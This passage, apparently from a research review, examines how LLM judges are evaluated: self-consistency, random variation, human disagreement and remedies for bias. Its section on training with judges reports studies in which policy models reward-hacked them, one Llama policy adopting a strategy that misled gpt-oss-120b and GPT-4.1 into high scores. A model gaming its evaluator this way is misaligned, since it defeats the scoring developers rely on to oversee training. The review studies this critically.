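We can also test a judge without reference verdicts by checking whether its preferences are consistent with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SAGE, a benchmark that does this. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, while one model writes all six in the hard version, so they are much closer in quality.

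The main measure is the share of pairs on which the judge gives incompatible verdicts in the two orders. A second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences, so at least one must be wrong.

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest rate of contradictory pairs on the hard version, at 25%, up from 7% on the easy one. According to the abstract, both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but GPT-5-Chat's rate in the detailed results is 44%. These rates reflect both position bias and chance, because the judges saw each pair only once in each order. A tie in one order and a winner in the other also counts as a contradiction, though it is a milder fault than choosing opposite winners.

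SAGE includes later versions of DeepSeek's V3 (the standard model in the earlier matched comparisons) and R1 (the reasoning model). The table gives the percentage of contradictory pairs for V3, then R1.

| Category | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.7 → 14.1 | 49.0 → 27.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 13.0 → 9.5 | 45.5 → 41.0 |
| Detailed instructions | 18.5 → 14.2 | 45.5 → 45.1 |
| Safety | 17.3 → 12.4 | 40.3 → 39.8 |
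| Staying on topic | 14.6 → 8.7 | 53.3 → 43.4 |

The reasoning model was more consistent in all ten comparisons. On the hard pairs, its advantage was largest in maths and close to zero for instructions and safety, broadly as the earlier results suggested. On the easy pairs, the gain was smallest in maths, perhaps because large differences in quality are visible without reasoning. The results do not fit a simple rule that reasoning helps only with checkable answers. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b also made its verdicts more consistent, though Feng and colleagues describe the improvement as minor.

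They attribute many of the contradictions to the judge changing its standard from one pair to the next. For example, a judge might favor brevity when comparing A with B and completeness when comparing B with C. When the judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, the rate of contradictory pairs fell by 16.1% in relative terms.

A judge that contradicts itself has made an error, but a consistent judge can also be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both of SAGE's measures and could still be wrong about most pairs. Across the thirteen models tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to make fewer errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. SAGE is therefore useful for comparing ordinary language models, which differ widely in ability, but it would be less useful for comparing judges that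 share a systematic preference.

### How often one judge disagrees with itself

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) directly measured how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. Two small standard models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The typical question was much steadier, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but on 28% of questions more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. On one reasoning question, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one.

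A second run can reverse the first more often than verdicts depart from the majority, because either run can be the exception. If a share f of the verdicts on a question departs from the majority, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). If f were 13.6% on every question, they would disagree 23.5% of the time. The actual rate should be lower because f varies so much between questions, but with only two possible verdicts f is at most a half, so the rate cannot be below 13.6%.

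These figures come from a stress test in which both answers in each pair were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the judges ran at a temperature of 1.0. The paper describes the repeated evaluations as identical, but according to its method section, the order of the answers was random in each trial, so some of the changes may come from position bias. The newer models in the October tests, some of them run at a temperature of zero, repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on preference pairs.

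On the factual pairs, the same models repeated between 97% and almost 100% of their verdicts. Haiku repeated 99.2% on factual pairs and 90.7% on preference pairs, and Qwen 97.4% and 91.1%. A study that reports only the robustness rate would therefore show these judges changing about 6 to 8 more verdicts per 100 on preference pairs than on factual pairs, even if a cue had no effect. Some of the susceptibility that the 2025 DeepSeek experiments found on preference questions may be this kind of noise.

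Yagubyan also points out that a comparison can look more decisive than the evidence supports. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the judges usually chose a winner when comparing them. The scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a larger gap, so the judges may have detected a real difference that didn't show up in the scores. They may also have turned a slight, meaningless preference into a win.

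Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. In his data, the majority of 11 repetitions matched the majority of all 50 in 95% of cases on average, though the most variable questions needed 15. Repetition does not remove bias, and it can make a biased judge wrong more often. If a cue raises the chance of choosing the worse answer to 60%, a single verdict is wrong 60% of the time, while the majority of 11 independent verdicts is wrong about 75% of the time.

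### Error and disagreement on subjective tasks

Anyone can show that a judge is wrong when it accepts 36 euros as the correct train fare. It is harder to tell when the judge prefers a casual explanation and the person who labeled the pair chose the formal one. The judge may be biased, the two answers may be equally good, the labeler may have been careless, or the judge may share a taste that many people have but the labeler doesn't. The disagreement counts as an error in the accuracy score in all four cases.

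Feng and colleagues tested how well people agree with one another by giving 20 graduate students a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each pair in each order, and their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself less often on both, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure measures disagreement between different people, who may each be consistent in their own judgments.

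Disagreement between people limits how accurate any judge can be. Suppose each label comes from one randomly chosen person, and a share f of people prefers the less popular answer in a pair. Even a judge that always picks the more popular answer would then disagree with a share f of the labels. Two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), so a disagreement rate of 33.2% gives an f of about 21% if f is the same for every pair. If people instead split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest, the average f is 33.2%. The best possible judge would therefore match between 67% and 79% of the labels.

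This is only a rough bound, because the students could also declare ties and the order of the answers may have influenced them. The five newer models matched 72 to 80% of the preference labels in CALM's set, which contains different and perhaps easier pairs. Scores in that range may reflect many errors or very few, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much a judge could improve.

People may also vote for qualities that researchers treat as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, with no way to assess the content. On pairs from MT-Bench, the conversations Zheng and colleagues used to compare judges with people, such a predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by responding to appearance alone. But good answers may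 also tend to be longer and better organised, which would make appearance a rough sign of quality rather than the reason for the vote. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the criterion. An angry tone should make no difference when the judge decides whether a sum is correct, but it matters when the judge decides which reply a worried customer would rather receive. CALM's prompt instructs the judge to choose the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better, and it lists helpfulness and creativity among the criteria. That instruction is so broad that reasonable people could disagree about whether tone should count. A more specific instruction would make it easier to call a changed verdict an error, but the judge would then be answering a narrower question than which answer people prefer.

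Some faults can be measured even when neither answer is clearly better. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content, so a judge that reliably favours the first is biased. The direction in which verdicts change also helps distinguish bias from noise. If verdicts shift towards whichever answer a majority is said to prefer, someone can exploit the judge by adding that claim. Changes that go equally in both directions are more likely to be noise on close decisions.

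## Judges used to train models on tasks without checkable answers

When a developer uses a judge to train a model, the model's answers change in response to the judge's verdicts, unlike the existing answers in a fixed test. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over thousands of prompts, this process pushes the policy toward whatever the judge rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns a higher reward by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing the task better.

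In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) used standard and reasoning judges to train policies on open-ended requests. Policies trained with standard judges easily exploited them. Those trained with reasoning judges got high scores from a stronger reference judge, but at least some did so by misleading that judge too.

### Why a fixed test can overstate robustness

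Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to an odd kind of answer that makes up one in a thousand answers in a test set. This lowers its measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But in training, every such answer earns a high reward, so the policy writes more of them, and eventually they may be most of what the judge scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead because in training the judge scores only the policy's own outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with it.

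Maths is a good place to study this, because a program can check the answers and reveal when the judge is wrong. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on maths problems with a judge as its only reward, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were right. They predicted which kind of faulty answer the policy would exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

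N is the number of answers per training step (256 in the paper's runs), p is the share of the policy's answers that have the fault before training, and FPR is the share of those faulty answers that the judge accepts. If the policy writes one kind of faulty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure (N × p × FPR) is about 6.1 rewarded answers per step. For another kind that the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7. The second fault would look worse in a test of the judge alone, but the policy is likely to learn to exploit the first one sooner.

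The fault with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the fault that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing, scoring 0.379 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other (0.933) in only one.

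Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce the faults, because it almost never produced them naturally. Their results therefore don't show how often a policy would exploit a judge in ordinary training, only that it can happen even when the task has a checkable answer. On such a task, though, the developer can at least use the checker to detect the exploitation or to replace the judge.

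### Training with a reference judge

Open-ended requests have no such checker, so Liu and colleagues used a strong language model instead. They took this design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiment had four steps.

1. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, scored answers from a public preference dataset on a scale from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
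2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. The standard judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the predicted score and s the reference score.
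3. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on new prompts.
4. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 further prompts at different stages of training.

Every judge learned from the same reference, so a gap between a training judge's scores and the reference scores indicates a fault in the training judge rather than a different standard of quality.

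Most policies eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, whether or not that judge reasoned. For policies trained with standard judges, the reference scores, which the paper plots but does not tabulate, rose at first and then fell while the training judge's scores kept rising. With larger standard judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With that judge, the researchers also penalized the Llama policy for drifting away from the original model, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the reward hacking.

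Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had reference scores that kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then steeply. Reference scores eventually fell for policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, though less than for policies trained with the standard judge of the same size.

### High scores for misleading outputs

The late, steep rise came from a strategy for misleading the judge, not from a sudden improvement in the answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it used this strategy consistently. The prompt for the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, already contained a warning about outputs designed to get a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target the strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to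 detect it.

The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training, on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where it compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", such as software and maths problems. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. It also includes OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, for comparison.

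| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, judge scoring single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama policy, judge comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |

These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style. Without it, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well above o3.

The first policy's results suggest that a judge is easier to mislead about creative writing than about software and maths, but the second policy's results count against this as a general rule. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 was misled even though it is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the other two. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so not every policy trained with a reasoning judge became this good at misleading other judges.

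### Reasoning effort and the reference judge's reasoning

To find out why the reasoning judges led to higher reference scores, Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 fixed examples and what happened to the policies trained with it. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

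| Training judge | Agreement | Policies under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 14B | 87.82 | reward hacking |
| Standard, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | lower scores on average than with high effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | more severe reward hacking than with medium effort |
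| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation | 85.10 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation | 85.99 | reward hacking |

Agreement with the reference judge on the fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The standard judge with rubrics (lists of criteria that the reference judge wrote for each request) had the highest agreement, but policies still exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference less often than either 14-billion-parameter standard judge, but its policies scored far better. The same reference judge was used to measure the judges' accuracy and later to score the policies, so a difference in standards cannot explain the mismatch. Higher accuracy also did not always mean less bias in static comparisons of matched pairs.

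The policies' reference scores improved as the judge's reasoning effort increased. The judges wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. Reasoning length may not be the only cause, because agreement with the reference also rose with effort and the low-effort judge had fewer training examples (125,000).

But reasoning alone did not prevent hacking. The judges in the last two rows also reasoned before scoring, but they learned only from the reference judge's scores, not its reasoning. The policies trained with them hacked them much as other policies hacked the standard judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that a judge learns more from feedback on its process than on its final score.

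A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses. The policy never interacts with the reference judge during training, so an output it developed to mislead the small judge can mislead the reference judge only if both have the same weakness. Judges trained without the reasoning would have different weaknesses, and the reference judge would detect when a policy exploited them. If this is right, the high scores from the reference judge partly measure how well the small judge copied its weaknesses. Having people, or judges from several other developers, score the same policies would help separate the two explanations.

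### What the result says about subjective tasks

Errors are often hard to identify on subjective tasks, but they are clear in the Llama policy's outputs, which earned high marks by misleading the judge rather than by suiting anyone's taste. A static test on preference pairs would have missed this weakness because its answers come from models that were not rewarded for writing such outputs. Training also lacked the usual warning sign, a falling reference score, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the policy's outputs.

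This affects how to read other training studies that favour judges with written assessments. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model to reply with empathy. Training with a reward model that returned only a number led to severe reward hacking, while training with one that wrote out its assessment was stable and rewards grew steadily. However, the Llama policy's rewards also grew steadily. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives more direct evidence from creative writing. Compared with the policy trained with a reward model that wrote out its assessment, the policy trained with a number-only one wrote answers that were 45% longer and had about seven times as much needless explanation. The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

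The March study has no human ratings apart from the researchers' own reading of the outputs, so it can't show whether the policies trained with reasoning judges improved in ways people would value before they began to mislead the judge. All the training judges were Qwen3 models, and both of the larger judges that were misled, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI. It is unknown whether the same outputs would mislead judges from other developers.

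### A reference checked against experts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as their reference. On a separate set of answers, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

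The researchers trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer open-ended medical and science questions. The training judge, either GPT-4o-mini (a standard model) or gpt-oss-120b, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

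| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two judges were only 4 to 6 points apart on the experts' fixed labels, but the gap was much larger in training. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. These results fit the idea that a reasoning judge is harder to exploit, but the two judges differ in much more than reasoning, and each configuration was trained only once.

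Even the policy trained with the stronger judge improved only by some standards. The panel of three models compared its medical answers with the original model's. When given the criteria, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The criteria help explain these changes, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

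The second comparison was also biased. Its prompt included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which probably favoured the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask doctors or patients which set of answers they preferred.

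## Which corrections reduce bias, and on which tasks

A remedy for a biased judge should bring back the verdicts that the judge would have given without the cue. Testing this requires three accuracies: a₀ without the cue, a₁ with the cue, and a₂ with both the cue and the remedy. The share of the lost accuracy that the remedy restores is

recovery = (a₂ − a₁) / (a₀ − a₁)

At 100%, the cue no longer lowers accuracy. Above 100%, the remedy has had some other effect, such as improving the judge's performance on the task or biasing it against any answer the cue supports. If the cue did not lower accuracy before the remedy, any gain must have another cause.

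By this measure, short additions to the prompt undid most of the harm from a false majority on preference pairs and from a false expert on chemistry questions. The evidence for other remedies comes mainly from tasks with a checkable answer. In most of the tests, only wrong answers come with the misleading cue, so a judge that distrusted every citation or majority would appear unbiased.

### Warnings, reflection and worked examples

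Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt in their 2025 cue experiments. A targeted prompt warned the judge about majorities, experts, answer order and irrelevant details. A reflection prompt told it to check its reasoning for bias and correct any it found, without naming a kind of bias. The third was five worked examples for each cue, with an explanation of why the cue should not matter.

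They tested these on one preference set, Truthy-DPO, and on the ten-option chemistry questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the five judges.

| Cue and questions | No cue | Cue | Targeted prompt | Reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preferences | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, preferences | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
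| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Under the majority cue, the three additions changed accuracy by +19, +10 and +27 points on the preference set, Truthy-DPO, and by −2, +8 and +4 points on the chemistry set. Wang and colleagues conclude that reflection suits factual tasks, while targeted prompts and examples suit preference tasks. But the false majority had not lowered average accuracy on chemistry, so the additions had no lost accuracy to restore there. The researchers chose these two sets as the most vulnerable of their kind, yet this cue affected each of them less than the other sets of its kind. Truthy-DPO lost 17 points, while the other preference sets lost between 19 and 38.

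The fairer comparison is between the two rows in which the cue did harm. The targeted prompt recovered 112% of the loss on preferences and 88% on chemistry, while reflection recovered 59% on preferences and 100% on chemistry. These differences are uncertain because the sets are small and because average accuracy on chemistry without a cue ranged from 47% to 55% across the four cue tests. Still, the targeted prompt worked about as well on preferences as on facts.

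Worked examples recovered 159% of the loss on preferences. They also raised accuracy by 14 points under the authority cue, which had lowered it by only one point. This suggests that the judges had begun to avoid the endorsed answer. In the two printed examples that contain an endorsement, a professor or 90% of chemistry students support the wrong option. A judge could learn from such examples to reject the endorsed option, which would always be correct in this test. Adding the same endorsement to the better answer in half of the pairs would show whether judges are doing this.

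The gain from examples on chemistry under the majority cue comes from one judge, Llama 3.3, which rose from 43% to 81% although it had answered only 35% of these questions correctly without a cue. The other four judges lost 5 points on average. Llama's 81% also matches R1's score in the same test, so a copying error is possible.

Reflection helped reasoning and standard models about equally, although Wang and colleagues describe it as particularly effective for reasoning models. Averaged over the four rows, it added about 9 points for the two reasoning models and 8 for the three standard ones. None of the additions did much to reduce position bias. They changed average accuracy by at most 5 points in either direction, and worked examples lowered it in every position condition.

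### General advice about sound reasoning

In the THEATER study, Wang and colleagues tested two prompts meant to make judges less susceptible to text that imitates reasoning. The targeted prompt told the judge to avoid hasty conclusions, check that each step follows, and look for substance behind elaborate wording. The reflection prompt asked the judge whether superficial features had influenced it and whether its reasoning was thorough. The researchers report gains of up to 10 points on chemistry tasks but little benefit on preference tasks, where the reflection prompt lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 8 points.

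The 8-point loss comes from one model, o1-mini. When the phrase "However, on the second thought" appeared between the answers, the reflection prompt cut o1-mini's accuracy on Truthy-DPO from 99% to 20%. The prompt seems to have reversed the model's bias towards the first answer, which was always the right one in that test. The accuracy of the other nine reasoning models changed by an average of 0.1 points.

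The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the three short cues and over the three fabricated arguments. The figures in parentheses leave out o1-mini.

| Prompt and inserted text | Preferences, standard | Preferences, reasoning | Chemistry, standard | Chemistry, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, short cues | +3 | −3 (+2) | +3 | +6 |
| Targeted, arguments | −6 | +3 | +7 | +5 |
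| Reflection, short cues | 0 | −4 (+1) | −1 | +7 |
| Reflection, arguments | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

On preference tasks, the clearest loss in accuracy was among standard models. When the inserted text was written as a reconsideration that ended in favor of the worse answer, the targeted prompt lowered their average accuracy by 12 points, and the four Qwen2.5 models lost between 15 and 23 points. The prompt ends by advising the judge to be willing to revise its position. Because the inserted text looks like such a revision, the advice may have made it seem like good practice.

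The gains on chemistry are more consistent, but many of them may have little to do with bias. The "wait" cue had lowered the reasoning models' scores by about 4 points, while the two prompts raised them by 9 and 10. The advice to check each step probably helped the models solve the problems. Running the same prompts on questions without a cue would show how much of the gain comes from better problem solving.

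Prompts helped on preferences in the April study but not here, for several reasons. The short cues had reduced the judges' accuracy much less than the false majority had, so there was less to restore. The April prompt also named the cue, and a judge can follow an instruction to ignore popular opinion even when it cannot determine which answer is better. General advice to reason soundly is useful in chemistry, where the judge can find a faulty step, but it helps little in choosing between two answers that are both correct.

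### Writing the evaluation plan first

Huang and colleagues proposed PlanJudge in January 2026 to remedy the errors they had found on BiasBench, the set of 80 pairs with attractive wrong answers. The judge first writes a plan for evaluating answers to the question, then follows it to compare the two answers. The plan may include a worked solution. The prompt for writing the plan contains the question but not the answers, so a polished answer cannot influence the criteria. For the train-ticket question, the plan might be to calculate the total first and consider style only if both answers have the correct total.

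The researchers tried plans they had written themselves for each type of problem, plans that the judge wrote, and a combination of the two. These are the accuracies on BiasBench, in percentages:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Researchers' plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
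| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

The combined plan raised R1's score from 52 to 78 correct items out of 80, an increase far too large to be due to chance. It also nearly closed the gap between R1 and V3, so R1's greater vulnerability on this set did not come from a fixed limit on its ability.

R1 made 13 more errors than V3, which the plan had to correct: five on length, three on concreteness and five on content continuation. Huang and colleagues propose that the cause is too much credit for length and detail, which could explain the eight errors on length and concreteness but not the five on content continuation.

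Whether the plans would work against other biases depends on how much they reveal about the test. Huang and colleagues print the plans they wrote for RewardBench but not the ones for BiasBench. The RewardBench plans describe what winning and losing answers usually look like in each category. In the Chat plan, for example, the better answer should be detailed and the worse one is typically brief. This guidance is useful on RewardBench but would lead the judge to the wrong answer on BiasBench's length items. If the BiasBench plans were equally specific, they warned the judge about the trap in each item, which a developer could not do in ordinary use.

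Plans written by the judge itself are better evidence of what would work elsewhere, although the prompt for writing them describes the domain. These plans raised both reasoning models by 16 points, left V3 unchanged, and lowered Qwen2.5-32B by 7.5 points. They only brought the reasoning judges up to the level of the standard judges without plans. The combined plan gave the reasoning judges another 11 to 16 points, but that further gain depended on help from the researchers.

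On LLMBar, the combined plan raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, but all four judges did worse on its GPTOut subset, where QwQ-32B fell from 89% to 74%. On RewardBench, R1 rose from 88% to 98% on safety, which fits earlier evidence that judges need a policy in the prompt for such cases. But it fell from 95% to 88% on maths and code, which suggests that a plan can interfere where a reasoning judge was already good at checking answers.

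Huang and colleagues report that R1's overall score on RewardBench rose from 91.1% to 92.5%, but the category scores imply that it fell to about 90.1%. The published totals for the other three judges are also higher than their category scores imply, so the claim that planning preserves accuracy needs checking.

None of these tests shows that planning reduces bias on questions of taste. The nearest evidence is RewardBench's Chat category, where V3 gained 4 points and the other three judges lost between 1 and 4. PlanJudge requires no training but adds a second call to the model. The plan does not depend on the answers, so a developer could avoid some of these extra calls by reusing it for every pair of answers to the same question. Feng and colleagues found that judges contradicted themselves less often when they used one written rubric per question, so reusing the plan might also make judges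 more consistent.

### A warning before the verdict or a critique after it

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) compared a warning with self-critique on three recent judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The warning named the bias and explained why the judge should ignore it. In self-critique, the judge gave a verdict, wrote an analysis of whether a named bias had influenced it, and then decided again. A third method followed the same procedure but took the analysis from RBD-8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of bias.

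The researchers built three new tests, for authority, assertive phrasing and formatting, each with 500 answer pairs. The first two use questions about common misconceptions, and the third uses maths solutions. Another model rewrote both answers in each pair, adding the cue being tested to the wrong one and making the right one plain, casual or hesitant. For example, one wrong answer calls it an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow after death.

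Opus judged 99.0% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer was assertive, but only 78.8% when the wrong answer claimed invented authority. The warning raised accuracy on the invented-authority pairs to 90.6%, and self-critique raised it to 84.4%. Gemma was more vulnerable to invented authority. It judged 51.0% of these pairs correctly with the ordinary prompt, 74.8% with the warning and 65.6% with self-critique.

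The table gives the average change across the three judges, in percentage points. For order, this is the change in how often the judge gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places.

| Cue | Questions | Warning | Self-critique | RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | maths | 0 | +7 | +6 |
| Formatting | maths | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Emotional tone | science | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| Invented authority | general facts | +16 | +10 | +7 |
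| Assertive phrasing | general facts | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Majority | preferences | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Order | preferences | +2 | +2 | −11 |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue, all except gpt-oss-120b on the order of the answers. Gains on the two preference tests were similar to those on most factual tests, but the three new tests are all factual, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to creative writing or open conversation.

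The study has no scores for the same pairs before the rewriting, so we cannot calculate how much of the lost accuracy each method restored. The cue also appears only on wrong answers in the new tests, which again favours a judge that has learned to mark down answers containing it. This matters especially for citations, because the newest judges Lukassen and colleagues tested already marked down better answers that carried a fake citation, and a stronger warning might make that worse.

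Self-critique corrected 28 of the 106 verdicts that Opus got wrong in the authority test, while the warning corrected 62 and introduced three new errors. When self-critique failed, Opus typically recognised that the cited claim was false but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The self-critique prompt told it to check whether bias had influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict was right, and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. A prompt to check correctness might have caught more of these errors.

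The published example of this failure is doubtful. The question is what link Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. One answer says there is no link between a vaccine and autism, but that the writer is not totally sure. The other says Wakefield documented such a link in a 1998 Lancet paper. He did claim this in the paper, which the journal later retracted. The second answer is misleading, but its citation is real, and a judge could choose that answer because it describes what the paper claimed.

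Part of the gain from self-critique may also come from the extra reasoning, because the critique goes through the case step by step while the ordinary prompt forbids any explanation. On maths questions with a long wrong answer, self-critique raised Gemma's score from 76% to 92%, and working through the problem again could have produced much of that gain. Yin and colleagues ruled out the concern that the judge simply defends its own verdict, since describing the verdict as another model's work changed the results by at most 0.8 points.

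In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which bias will occur. Opus gained an average of 1.8 points over the seven tests when the critique prompt asked about "any systematic bias", and 3.1 when it named the right bias. The general critique's gain was therefore over 40% smaller, although Yin and colleagues call it nearly as effective. The warning against position bias has a similar weakness. It told judges to reconsider if they were leaning towards the first answer, which could push them towards the second. Opus was slightly less consistent with the warning than without it.

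A warning adds a few lines to the prompt. Self-critique needs two more calls to the model for each verdict. RBD-8B also needs training data, and it lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and new cue. Its largest loss, however, was on position bias, which it had been trained to detect. Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60% after RBD-8B's feedback.

### Training the judge to ignore cues

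A developer can train the judge on examples in which a biasing cue accompanies the worse answer, instead of correcting each verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) does this and introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve biases. The benchmark starts from human preference pairs, unlike most tests of remedies. For style biases, one model adds the stylistic feature to the rejected answer and removes it from the preferred one. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks that the preferred answer is still better.

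The benchmark's main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. This keeps a judge's lack of knowledge from counting as bias, but the measure still includes changes due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2%, DeepSeek-R1 11.8%, o4-mini 12.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.2%. R1 changed 444 verdicts from right to wrong and 222 from wrong to right, so a substantial part of its score may be due to chance.

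Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, a standard model, scored 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning within a matched pair of models. Gemini's check also removes pairs in which the added feature would have misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs may be easier for other strong judges.

To train more robust judges, the researchers generated rejected answers that contained the cues. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write a verdict. For judges that return only a number, they used contrastive learning, which increases the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. They report that both methods reduced bias while largely preserving general accuracy.

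A judge trained this way needs no extra calls in use, but the developer must be able to change its weights, which rules out most commercial models. Training can also overcorrect. If only rejected answers carry citations or confident wording during training, the judge can learn to reject good answers that have those features. The same list of biases guided both the training and the benchmark, so a stronger test would leave some biases out of the training. This matters because what RBD-8B had learned about four biases often didn't transfer to three others.

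### A second model as auditor

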